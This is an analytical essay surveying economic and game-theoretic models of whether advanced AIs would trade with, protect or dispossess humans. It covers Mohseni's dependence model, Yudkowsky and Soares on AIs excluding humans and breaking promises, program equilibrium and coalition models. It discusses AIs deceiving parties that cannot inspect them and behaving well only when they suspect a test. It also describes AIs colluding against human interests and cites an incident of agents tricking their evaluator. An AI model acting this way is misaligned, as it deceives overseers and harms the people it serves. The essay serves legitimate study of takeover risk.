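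In the credit model, the AI has only one opportunity to take from humans, so it has no reason to preserve their future output. If they produce a surplus, it steals the surplus. They therefore make only enough to live on and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. The AI gets E from trade, I from ignoring them and s from stealing what little they have, with E > I > s. Because the zinc arrives later, its value to the AI is βE, where β is the discount factor for the delay. The AI pays if βE is at least I, or

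β ≥ I/E.

With E = 5 and I = 4, it pays if β is at least 0.8. If β is lower, it ignores the humans, who remain poor but are left alone. Thompson adapted this model from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

The credit model's result, that people could trade with an AI even in the worst position, depends on a change in the payoffs. In the flight and tax models, stealing from a depleted population was worth more to the AI than trade, and here it is worth less. Under the earlier ranking, the AI would never pay in advance. Thompson justifies the new ranking by arguing that an AI has better uses for its energy and attention than robbing people who own almost nothing. This is plausible for unmined zinc, but the AI could take the mine itself, which Thompson's humans have no way to withhold.

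Thompson concludes that an AI would confiscate everything only if enforcement, exit and patience all failed. In the models, people must also produce more for the AI with their resources than it could produce with those resources itself. Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting, and suggests that they could bribe it to stop, though it is hard to see what they could offer.

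### How much an AI would pay for what humans supply

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what happens as AIs come to need humans less. The paper's test is whether humans end up at least as well off as they were before AI, which is a stricter standard than survival.

In the model, humans get a share x of a fixed stock of resources and an AI gets the rest. The AI doesn't care about humans, but it may need their labour, institutions and infrastructure. If x is large enough to sustain these, the AI's share is fully productive. Otherwise, the AI produces only a fraction θ of what it would at full productivity. Mohseni calls θ the AI's *independence*, so 1 − θ is its dependence. At θ = 0 the AI produces nothing without humans, and at θ = 1 its share is just as productive without them.

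Let κ be what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. If it takes everything and manages alone, it gets κθ. If it leaves humans a share x and they cooperate, it gets κ(1 − x). It gains from the arrangement only if 1 − x is greater than θ, or

x < 1 − θ.

The AI's capability, κ, cancels out because an AI a thousand times as capable gains a thousand times as much from human cooperation, but each unit of resources it gives up is also worth a thousand times as much to it. Greater capability reduces how much the AI would give up only by making it less dependent on humans.

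Humans, for their part, need some share h to be as well off as before. An exchange that benefits both sides is therefore possible only if

θ < 1 − h.

This assumes that h is also enough to keep people working. If they need a larger share to keep working, that share replaces h in the condition.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, humans with a share x of the resources then get a payoff of 1 − e^(−4x). Before AI, they had all the resources at a quarter of that productivity, for a payoff of 1 − e^(−1). They therefore need a share of 0.25 to be as well off as before, and exchange can give them that only while θ is below 0.75. The table shows the largest share the AI could give them without ending up worse off from the exchange, assuming a very small share is enough to keep them working.

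| Independence θ | Largest share for humans | Human payoff compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 137% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 29% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

At θ = 0.8, people still provide a fifth of the AI's output. But the AI would get 80% of κ on its own and only 75% if it gave them the quarter they need. Comparative advantage doesn't change this because, as Mohseni points out, it means only that θ is below 1, while humans need to add more value than they consume.

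The figures in the table are also the most that humans could get. Their share of the gain depends on bargaining power, which includes patience, speed and the ability to make commitments. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them only what it took to keep them working or what they could get if talks failed, whichever was more. Suppose 5% of resources would keep them working, and failed talks would leave them with half of what they had before AI. They would then get about half of what they had before, even if the AI depended on them completely. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameters. A mutually beneficial exchange was possible in 62.3% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges chosen and are not probabilities.

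### Would competition among AIs raise the price?

If several AIs wanted to work with the same people, they would bid against one another. The winner gets κ(1 − x) and each loser gets κθ, so they will bid until x reaches 1 − θ, where humans receive the whole value of their cooperation. No AI will bid higher, however many are competing, because it would then do better by losing. At θ = 0.9, a thousand competing AIs would still leave humans with at most a tenth of the resources and about half their former payoff. Copies of one model, or AIs run by one company, might not bid against each other at all.

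This also limits the protection people could get from fleeing in Thompson's model. Rivals would take less from people to attract them only while people brought something worth having. As θ approached 1, an AI would lose little by driving people away, and its rivals would have little reason to take them in.

Competition can also work against humans. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, the groups will undercut each other until all of them get only what they would have had without an agreement. Mohseni therefore expects the leverage to belong to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips. In one calculated example, a group that makes up 5% of the population and controls such an input stays above its old standard of living until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. For the other 95%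 to do the same, the AI must already care about them a great deal at θ = 0.5, partly because Mohseni assumes they bargain from a weaker position.

### Threats, growth and law

Humans who can damage an AI may have some leverage over it even if it doesn't need them. In Mohseni's model, the AI will accept an arrangement that keeps humans at their old level only if h is less than the AI's dependence on them plus the damage they could do, measured as a fraction of κ. At θ = 0.9 and h = 0.25, they would have to be able to destroy more than 15% of what the AI could produce at its best. Salib and Goldstein's plan to cripple chip production is a threat of this kind. If the AI's capacity grew tenfold, the same damage would fall from 15% of capacity to 1.5%, so humans would have to be able to do more damage as the AI grew.

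Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted, such as the one between cells and the mitochondria that supply their energy. Mohseni replies that in these cases the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them. Domesticated animals survive in large numbers, but their owners decide the conditions they live under.

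A stronger objection is that economic growth could greatly reduce the share of resources humans need. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, humans could maintain their previous standard of living with a share of only 0.01, which exchange could secure until θ reached 0.99. Mohseni accepts this but points out that a fully independent AI would still lose something by leaving them even that much. People also need some minimum of land, food and energy. Before full independence, the outcome depends on whether the share people need falls faster than the AI's dependence on them. Exchange can secure a share of 0.05 at θ = 0.9, but not a share of 0.02 at θ = 0.99.

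Mohseni assumes that independence rises with capability and doesn't try to prove it. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, θ might never get close to 1. An AI that didn't need humans might also leave them alone, and Mohseni agrees that they would then keep what they had. But leaving them alone would require the AI to have no use for their resources. An AI with open-ended goals could outbid them for land and energy without starting a war.

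The last objection is that law could protect people after their work had lost its value, as Hanson and Assadi hope. Mohseni replies that somebody would have to enforce the law. If another AI enforced it, people would depend on whether that AI cared about them. If each AI were built to obey it, that would be a form of alignment, and Mohseni argues separately that selection among AIs could erode it. Assadi would not accept that the enforcer has to care about humans, because an AI might defend their property out of fear for its own. In Mohseni's model, other AIs' reactions would count as damage to an AI that robs humans. To deter a fully independent AI, that damage would have to exceed the whole share that humans need, which is a quarter of the AI's potential output if human productivity had risen fourfold, or a hundredth if it had risen a hundredfold.

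## Third view: strong AIs will respect each other's holdings and leave humans out

Hanson and Assadi think AIs will need property law among themselves and that humans will share its protection. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt both claims. They think it is hard to predict whether there will be a society of AIs, since one AI might gain a decisive lead or several might combine into one. In their view, even if many AIs of similar ability had to keep the peace, the AIs could do it with rules that cover only AIs.

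### Mine and yours

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two AIs that agree on who owns what and promise not to touch each other's property without negotiating a trade. To prevent a fight, the agreement has to cover whatever the two AIs might fight over. It doesn't have to assign anything to humans, who could not put up much of a fight.

Suppose two AIs each hold 30% of the world's resources, humans hold the other 40%, and the AIs no longer need human work. A rule that protects everyone leaves each AI with 30%. A rule that protects only AIs lets them split the human share and end up with 50% each. Either rule would keep the peace between the AIs, and both prefer the one that leaves humans out. *Cooperation with and between AGIs*, a 2022 blog post that responds to earlier arguments by Yudkowsky, describes how AIs could have voluntary dealings and checks and balances among themselves and still act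 towards humans like a government that nobody checks.

Assadi objects that an AI that robbed humans would look like a thief to other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody who sees a farmer collect eggs from a hen in his barn takes him for a thief. In the reputation models, an action changes observers' beliefs about a player only if some types of player are more likely than others to take it. Honest and dishonest farmers both collect eggs, so a neighbour who sees a farmer do it learns nothing about his honesty. If AIs that deal honestly with other AIs were as likely to rob humans as dishonest ones, other AIs would likewise learn nothing about an AI's honesty toward them from seeing it rob humans.

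The example relies on the farmer and the neighbour sharing a law under which the hen belongs to the farmer. The neighbour would be alarmed to see the farmer take eggs from somebody else's barn. Humans start out as owners under the law that AIs would inherit, so the AIs would have to stop thinking of humans as owners before they could leave them out.

Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is about whether such a law could last. They imagine a city whose founders give most of the property to mice. The mice make the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it, and the human residents must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that before long the humans would hold almost all the real power. They think the starting point is unstable, but they don't claim to know when the change would come or what government would follow. Their prediction is hard to dispute in the case of mice,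 which can't understand that they own anything or object when someone takes it. Humans can do both, so the comparison works only if the gap in ability matters more than that difference.

### Why honesty towards humans need not become a habit

People often keep promises even when they have nothing to gain by it. AIs that became honest with humans for the sake of their reputation might also stay honest out of habit. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of the supplement.

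Yudkowsky and Soares explain human honour by noting that the benefits of a good reputation lie far in the future. This made it hard for natural selection to produce genes that would make people keep only the promises that mattered to their reputation. A general distaste for lying and cheating evolved more easily, and people still feel it when nobody will ever find out. An AI could get the same practical benefits by working out when honesty is useful. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, would produce the same general distaste.

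Developers could also train an AI to keep its promises. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to produce a distorted preference, as evolution produced a taste for ice cream when it was selecting for reproductive success. They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, particularly if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they don't think a promise would survive the AI's growth into a superintelligence, and they point out that few adults feel bound by what they promised at age four. The history of human honour shows that other minds could lack it, but it is weaker evidence that deliberate training would fail to instil it.

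An AI without the habit of keeping its word would have to calculate whether doing so was in its interest. Once it was too strong for humans to punish, it would have no reason to keep its word, like a player in the last round of a repeated game.

### Programs that read each other

The same reasoning seems to rule out honesty between two AIs that meet only once. Suppose each can honour or take the other's holdings, with these payoffs:

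| | B honours | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| A honours | 2 each | A −1, B 3 |
| A takes | A 3, B −1 | 0 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each AI gets 1 more by taking, whatever the other does, so both take and both get 0.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game by letting each player submit a computer program that reads the other's program before it acts. If both AIs submit a program that honours when the other program's text is identical to its own and takes otherwise, both honour and each gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program finds a mismatch and takes. A then gets 0 by taking and −1 by honouring, so it can't gain by switching. Tennenholtz called such a combination a *program equilibrium*, meaning that no player can do better by submitting a different program.

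If the AIs had to rely on repeated play instead, the basic condition would require a discount factor of at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or 1/3. When they can read each other's programs, A can never get the payoff of 3, because B's program won't honour A's holdings if A takes B's. A can get only 2 or 0, and it prefers 2 even if the two will never meet again and nobody is watching. Neither AI needs to guess what the other will do from its past conduct, because each can read the other's program.

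Tennenholtz extended the result to any number of players and any game. Each program lists the agreed action for every player and a punishment for any player whose program differs from the rest, which holds that player to its minmax payoff. The players can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least its minmax payoff. This is a folk theorem for a single encounter. It avoids the problem of Colin's threat to Rowena because the programs fix the punishment in advance, so nobody has to choose afterwards whether to carry it out.

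Like the original folk theorem, this one allows many outcomes. The two AIs could enforce a rule that protects humans just as easily as one that strips them of everything, since either AI's program could punish the other for robbing a human. Reading each other's programs would therefore make exclusion possible but not inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of exclusion also depends on the claim that AIs would prefer to divide what humans own among themselves.

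Tennenholtz's program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. The code of two AIs from different companies would have no chance of matching.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, removed the need for identical code. Its approach is easiest to see in a program called FairBot, which honours the other party's holdings only if it can prove that the other party will honour its own. When FairBot meets another FairBot, this looks circular, since each waits for proof about the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem breaks the circle:

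1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots honour each other's holdings.
2. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find it and honour, so P would be true.
3. Step 2 is itself a proof that if P is provable, then P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, whenever a formal system of this kind can prove such a conditional, it can also prove P.
5. So a proof of P exists, both FairBots find it, and both honour.

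This works even if the two programs are written in different languages. FairBot also never honours a party that takes from it, because it honours a party only after proving that the party will honour it in return, and whatever it proves is true.

### The party that cannot read

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied programs that learn only part of each other's code. They say a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a player takes in every equilibrium where neither side chooses its program at random, because switching from honouring to taking raises its payoff by 1 and the other side can't respond to a change it can't see.

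An AI dealing with a person who can't interpret its code could replace an honest program with a dishonest one without the person noticing. The person therefore expects the AI to take and does better by taking too, so both get 0. Even if the AI could read the person perfectly, that would not help, because the person needs to verify the AI's conduct.

Trusting the AI anyway would be worse. Duclaux and colleagues studied a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. They matched it against its mirror image, a program that honours unless it can prove that the other party will take. Swapping "honour" and "take" throughout one program produces the other, so by symmetry they must do opposite things. FairBot never honours a party that takes, so FairBot takes and the trusting program honours. The result is the same whatever the limit on proof length.

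Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one nothing, so the buyer should take the car only if it has at least an 80% chance of working. But the salesman can tell who knows about cars, and he brings out the broken ones for customers who don't. He might still be honest with mechanics. In the same way, an AI might keep its agreements with parties that can check its intentions and break them with everyone else.

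They apply this to a laboratory that wants to make a deal with its own AI. A reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the laboratory's AI, so both sides would benefit from an agreement. Even if the AI could bind itself, the laboratory couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. The AI could offer tools for inspecting its mind, but the laboratory wouldn't know whether they worked. The laboratory would also have to predict how the AI would reason after becoming far more intelligent, which is harder than reading its present intentions.

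### Building a successor together

Two AIs that couldn't read each other well enough to trust each other might still build a third AI that both trusted. Wei Dai suggested an early version of this on a mailing list, in *trade or merge?* (2008). Companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trade involves bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because each side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers serve the owners. Dai thought AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do, because they could create a new AI to pursue their joint goals.

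Yudkowsky and Soares add that the original AIs could hand over power in small instalments until their successor was strong enough to carry out the deal. Smaller instalments also leave each side less to gain by cheating at any one step.

A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, suggests that AIs might merge by combining their utility functions, the formal descriptions of what they want. The post contrasts this with Hanson's comparison of humans to retirees, who depend on the robots needing laws among themselves. Merged AIs would have little need for such laws, and the AI they formed would respect human holdings only as far as the original AIs' goals required. Humans could ask to be included in the merger, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could propose a trustworthy design for the new AI or recognise a design that would cheat them.

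### How well can AIs read each other?

The programs in these models are short, but Assadi objects that neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them. Assadi is not sure that sharing weights, the numbers that make up a network, gives AIs an advantage over people, whose brains can also be scanned. Filan thought the difference was more significant, and pointed out on AXRP that a developer can record an AI's training data and look at every neuron. He wished that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, were further along, but he and Assadi agreed that it was ahead of human neuroscience.

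An AI might not have to understand another network if it could run a copy and watch what it did. Assadi would like to simulate a possible business partner in a thousand situations to see whether the partner would defraud him. Two AIs that simulate each other risk an endless regress, in which A simulates B simulating A, and so on. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that avoids this. With a small probability it honours the other program's holdings without running a simulation, and otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. If that probability is 5%, a chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average, and two such programs always honour each other's holdings. Against a program that always takes, this one honours only 5% of the time, so the taker's average payoff is 0.15 instead of 2.

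Simulating a network shows how it behaves only in the situations someone thought to try, and Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player can still cheat undetectably in any other situation. Testing also deters cheating only if the player can't tell tests from reality. Researchers already worry that AI systems can, and an AI that behaves well whenever it suspects a simulation would pass all thousand of Assadi's tests.

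AIs may not need to read each other perfectly to cooperate, however. Duclaux and colleagues ran prisoner's dilemmas among eight simple programs and varied how much information each received about its opponent. They measured transparency from 0, meaning no information, to 1, meaning enough to identify which of the eight the opponent was. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full transparency. When the required probability was 50%, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a transparency of 0.14 if the signals were about behaviour, and at 0.07 if they were about the code. When the required probability was 80%, the threshold for behavioural signals was 0.48, and at 0.47 every equilibrium was mutual defection. When certainty was required, programs needed full transparency to cooperate.

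They also simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. All the populations reached full cooperation above the threshold, and none did below it. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, since AIs could cooperate long before they could read each other completely. But the figures measure how hard it is to tell eight known programs apart, and nobody has comparable figures for two large neural networks.

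Duclaux and colleagues write that their theory needs much more work before it applies to such networks. They expect interpretability to help by identifying the parts of a model's internal computation that other agents could use to predict its behaviour. As of late 2026, mutual inspection works in proofs and in experiments with toy programs, but its use between advanced AIs is still a forecast.

AIs can sometimes cooperate without it. Duclaux and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents worked together to trick their evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others, with no apparent benefit to themselves. All the agents came from one company, so the incident is poor evidence of how AIs with conflicting goals would treat one another.

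### Where would the line fall?

If inspection remains imperfect, AIs will still have to judge one another partly by past conduct. Assadi argues that the incentives behind property rights would then continue to constrain them. Assadi's focal-point argument and the exclusion argument conflict on how AIs would react to seeing another AI rob humans.

Because inspection is imperfect, it is also unclear who would belong to the group whose members respect each other's holdings. An AI not sophisticated enough to find a back door in a jointly built enforcer would be excluded for the same reason as humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if there is a natural group of minds able to spot swindlers, humans are very unlikely to be in it. It doesn't follow from their argument that all the powerful AIs would be in it.

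On AXRP, Filan argued it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already made every great leap in the ability to coordinate. He thought it almost as unlikely that exactly one leap remained. If there are several, AIs that have made the next one may expect others to leave them behind in turn, which gives them the reason for restraint that Assadi's argument relies on. Filan suggested high-quality simulation of other minds as one possible leap but couldn't name any others. Assadi thought some AIs would miss each leap and still be useful for other work.

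Strong AIs might instead respect the holdings only of agents similar to themselves. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) shows that programs can cooperate when each receives only a number measuring how much the other resembles it. AIs would find this much easier than inspecting each other's internal workings. A similarity test would leave out humans, who resemble no AI closely, but it could also leave out AIs from a different developer or older versions of the same model.

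## Several strong AIs: can the weak be dispossessed without alarming the rest?

Assadi expects that an AI robbing humans would frighten the other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it would alarm them no more than a farmer collecting eggs alarms his neighbour. The outcome depends on these other AIs, which are strong, have holdings to lose and could stop the robbery if enough of them tried. Political scientists and economists have modelled observers in this position, though their models describe rulers and factions.

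### A ruler who robs one group at a time

No court can force a ruler to respect citizens' rights if the ruler controls the police and the army. Weingast (1997) argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* that citizens have to enforce their rights themselves, and that the difficulty is coordinating. A ruler who would fall if every group resisted may survive if only one does. The ruler can therefore rob one group and pay another not to resist.

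Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, assigned payoffs to Weingast's game and had people play it. A ruler faces two groups, A and B. A robbed group loses 6, but the ruler gains only 3 because half of the loot is wasted. If the ruler robs only A, it gives 1 of its 3 to B. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist, which costs 1 whether or not it works. The robbery fails only if both resist. The table shows how each party's payoff differs from a round in which the ruler robs neither group.

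| What happens | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler robs A, nobody resists | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Ruler robs A, only A resists | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Ruler robs A, both resist | no gain | −1 | −1 |
| Ruler robs both, nobody resists | +6 | −6 | −6 |

In a single encounter, B gains 1 by acquiescing and loses 1 by helping to defeat the robbery, so it acquiesces. A foresees this and doesn't resist, because resisting alone would lose it 1. The ruler can safely rob either group, or even both if each expects the other to do nothing, so leaving both groups alone is not an equilibrium.

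It can become one if the game is repeated. Suppose each group resists every robbery, including robberies of the other group, as long as the other has always done the same. If either ever acquiesces, the ruler robs both from then on and nobody resists. When the ruler offers B a share of A's property, B can gain 1 now and lose 6 in every later round, or lose 1 now and nothing afterwards. Resisting is at least as good when

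6δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, δ ≥ 1/4.

Even rather impatient groups can therefore protect each other, and a ruler who expects this robs nobody. But at any δ, the repeated game also has an equilibrium in which the ruler robs A in every round and neither group resists, because each expects the other not to. The players and their possible payoffs are the same in both equilibria. The groups deter the ruler only if both would resist an attack on either one.

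Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Many Tories had tolerated royal attacks on their Whig rivals, until James II turned on the Tories too. Leading members of both parties then joined in removing him, and the Declaration of Rights listed what later monarchs were not to do. The Tories could turn against the king so late because the Whigs were still worth having as allies.

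Mutual defense among AIs might not protect humans. In Weingast's game, B defends A today so that A will defend B tomorrow. Suppose the ruler is one powerful AI, two other AIs can stop it if they act together, and humans cannot affect whether resistance succeeds. The two AIs could agree to resist attacks on each other and ignore attacks on humans. By the same calculation, this agreement holds whenever δ is at least 1/4. An agreement to resist attacks on humans too would hold at the same δ, provided that each AI treated a failure to defend humans as it would a failure to defend an AI. Both agreements are possible in the model, but the two AIs do better under the one that excludes humans if the ruler shares what it takes from humans with them.

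The choice between them depends partly on what AIs would recognise as a violation. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) study legal orders in which ordinary people punish offenders, for instance by refusing to deal with them. People will punish together only if they share a scheme for classifying conduct as punishable or not. Hadfield and Weingast's model predicts that such coordination works only if the institution that states the scheme has certain qualities, including stability, universality and clarity.

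A rule that protects only AIs is less universal than one that protects every owner, but it could be just as clear in the simplest cases, such as a house with a person in it. It would be much less clear for a company whose shareholders include humans, AIs, and funds that invest for both. Assadi's argument is stronger for such mixed property, since an AI could hardly cancel the human shares without making the other shareholders wonder whether their own were safe. Critch's boundaries, by contrast, would give the strongest protection to bodies and homes.

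### Punishing the group that resists

Weingast used repetition to explain how groups can unite against a ruler. Cason and Mui point out that repetition also helps the ruler. A ruler who robs group A and offers group B a share can threaten to reverse their roles next time if B resists. B would then have to hope that A would resist on its behalf.

Participants playing the ruler did this in the laboratory. Cason and Mui ran several repeated versions of the game with 378 participants. In one version, the same three people played together for eight rounds. In nine of the games where the ruler kept robbing in at least six rounds, only the favoured group had resisted in the first round, and the ruler turned on that group in eight of the nine. In another 13, both groups had resisted in the first round, and the ruler turned on the previously favoured group in 10.

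Resistance was risky, but it was usually how groups got the ruler to stop. In 30 of the eight-round games, the ruler tried robbing one group and later gave up, and the favoured group had resisted in 26 of these. Repetition reduced robbery compared with single encounters, but rulers in the repeated games still robbed one group at least half the time when the groups couldn't communicate.

Favoured groups resisted more often when the experimenters reshuffled the groups' labels each round, so that the ruler couldn't tell which group had resisted before. Robbery also fell substantially when the two groups could exchange private messages about their intentions. The favoured group's message was crucial because, unlike the victim, that group had no obvious reason to want resistance. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found the same rates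 of robbery and resistance whether one person or a group of people made each decision.

If AIs behaved the same way, protests from humans would do little to stop a robbery. AIs that stood to gain from it would have to tell one another that they were going to resist, preferably without the robber finding out. The experiments probably overstate how willing such AIs would be to resist. Cason and Mui explain some of the resistance by supposing that certain people dislike robbery enough to pay to stop it, even when it benefits them. AIs that didn't care about humans would have no such motive to protect them.

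### Which parties are safe in a coalition?

Weingast's ruler can rob one group only if the other acquiesces. In 2008, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked a more general question about who gets eliminated when parties have different amounts of power and nobody can make binding promises. In their model, any group with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else. This leaves more for the survivors, so each party prefers the smallest ruling group that includes itself.

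Removing others is dangerous because the survivors may turn on one another next. A group is *self-enforcing* if no smaller group inside it both has more than half of the group's power and is itself self-enforcing. The second condition matters because members won't join a purge that leaves them exposed to another purge.

Suppose three AIs, A, B and C, have powers 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could remove the third, since even A and B together have 7 out of 12. But once only two were left, the stronger would have more than half of the remaining power and could remove the weaker. If B and C removed A, for example, C would then remove B, so B refuses to take part. The weaker member of every pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three are safe, including the weakest.

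If we add humans with a power of 0.1, the three AIs have 12 of the total 12.1 and can easily remove them. The same three AIs remain, with the same powers as before, and that group is self-enforcing. No AI becomes less safe by taking part. Even A, the weakest AI, is not at risk of being removed next, because B still needs it as a counterweight to C.

Weakness alone doesn't explain why the humans lose in the first example. Suppose instead that there are only two AIs, with power 5 and 4.95, and humans again have 0.1. If the AIs removed the humans, the stronger AI would have more than half of the remaining power and would remove the weaker one. The weaker AI therefore protects the humans, because together they have 5.05, just enough to hold off the stronger AI. Humans are *pivotal* here, meaning that the balance between the others depends on them.

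This protection is fragile. If both AIs became three times as powerful while humans stayed the same, the gap between the AIs would grow from 0.05 to 0.15. Human support would no longer close it, and the stronger AI could remove everyone else. A weak party's support can decide the outcome only when the rivals are almost exactly matched, and growth in the rivals' power widens the gap that support must close, even if the ratio between them stays the same.

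The number of strong parties also matters. If their powers are nearly equal, a group of three is stable, but a group of four is not, because any three members can remove the fourth and then be safe from one another. Groups of five and six would also shrink to three. The next stable size is seven, because three members are not a majority and any larger majority would itself break up, and the one after that is 15. Many AIs would therefore have good reason to fear one another, but they would gain nothing from protecting humans unless humans had enough power to change which groups held a majority.

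AIs that could inspect one another's programs might make the binding promises that this model rules out. B and C could then remove A and bind themselves to share what it owned. But A could offer B the same deal against C, or C the same deal against B. No AI could be sure of staying in the winning pair, so all three might welcome a rule against dispossession. That rule would need to cover only the three AIs, so it could leave humans unprotected.

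### When relative power shifts

In these examples, each party's power stays fixed unless the party is eliminated. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) develops a broader theory in which each decision changes who will hold power later, and so which decisions will follow. In this theory, an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that powerful groups would prefer are unstable. A group may reject a change it would like if that change would lead to a further one it would dislike.

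Assadi's argument that AIs will fear being dispossessed next has this form. That fear does not protect humans if a world that protects only AIs is stable, as it is when the AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5.

But the robbery could change those powers. Suppose humans can't defend themselves but own resources that would add 2.5 to the power of whoever took them. If C took everything, its power would rise from 5 to 7.5, more than A and B's combined 7. It could then rob them both. So A and B would have to stop C, which would also protect human property.

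The other AIs would have no such reason to stop a partition. If the AIs divided the humans' resources in proportion to the power each AI already had, A would have about 3.6, B 4.8 and C 6. No AI would have a majority, and each would be richer. Whether the other AIs are alarmed therefore depends on who gets the resources, and sharing them could prevent that alarm. Humans would be safer if the AIs found it hard to agree on shares, or hard to verify that none had taken more than agreed.

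Power can also shift for reasons that have nothing to do with humans. If C's power grew from 5 to 8 through its own research, it would have a majority without robbing anyone. Nothing in the coalition model would then restrain it, whether or not A and B had respected human property. A norm could restrain C only if C expected to be weak one day and expected the norm to last until then.

### What the fear of being next is worth

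We can calculate how strong that expectation would have to be. Suppose an AI can gain h by robbing humans now. In each later round, it becomes the weakest AI with probability λ, if it hasn't already. If the other AIs no longer respect the property of the weak by then, it loses L. Let k be the probability that robbing humans breaks the norm that would otherwise have protected the AI.

The probability that the AI first becomes the weakest in round t is λ(1 − λ)ᵗ⁻¹, and a loss in that round counts for δᵗ of its full value today. Adding up all the rounds gives an expected loss of

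k · δλL / (1 − δ(1 − λ)).

The AI holds back if this expected loss exceeds h. With δ = 0.95, λ = 0.02, L = 100 and h = 5, the expected loss is about 27.5 × k, so the AI holds back only if k is above 0.18. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Case | k needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| δ = 0.95, λ = 0.02, L = 100, h = 5 | 0.18 |
| More patient AI, δ = 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Less patient AI, δ = 0.8 | 0.68 |
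| Slower turnover, λ = 0.005 | 0.58 |
| Very slow turnover, λ = 0.001 | impossible |
| Less left to lose, L = 20 | 0.91 |
| Larger prize, h = 20 | 0.73 |
| Very large prize, h = 30 | impossible |

Patience lowers the required k. As δ approaches 1, an AI that is certain to become the weakest one day cares about that loss almost as much as if it came today, and the required k falls towards h/L, or 0.05. Risk aversion also lowers it. If the AI owned 100, valued its wealth by its square root and stood to lose everything, the required k in the first row would be about 0.09.

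Other rows are less reassuring. An AI has little to fear if it expects to stay on top for a very long time, or if it can pass on most of its wealth before it falls behind. While humans still own most things, h would be large compared with L, so AIs' fear of being next could be far too weak to protect humans, who would have to rely on AIs still needing them. A modest k would be enough only once AIs owned much more than humans.

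The calculation also leaves out the other AIs' losses. Suppose ten AIs are in the position described in the first row. If one robs humans, it gains 5, while each of the ten bears an expected loss of 27.5k. The robber gains on balance if k is below 0.18, but the ten together lose if k is above 0.018. Between those two values, the other nine have reason to stop the robber. This supports Assadi's suggestion that AIs might police one another, although each would prefer to leave it to the rest. If all ten robbed humans together and split the 5 equally, each would get 0.5, and the robbery would be worthwhile only if k were below 0.018.

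Assadi's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is largely about the size of k. It could be close to 1 if AIs regard taking human property as theft, but if they regard it as like collecting eggs, k is close to 0 and no realistic amount of patience or caution would make up for that. Neither side has measured k, and their arguments bear on it only indirectly.

The reason AIs gave for robbing humans could make a large difference. If they took human property because humans no longer produced anything, the same reason would apply to every obsolete AI, as Assadi says. If they took it because humans were not AIs, or because humans could never take part in mutual inspection, an obsolete AI would have less to fear. AIs that wanted to rob humans safely would therefore choose a reason that could never apply to themselves. Assadi's best answer is that these AIs couldn't bind their successors to that reason.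 Newer AIs would have an interest in reading the precedent more broadly, and nobody would be strong enough to hold them to the narrow reading.

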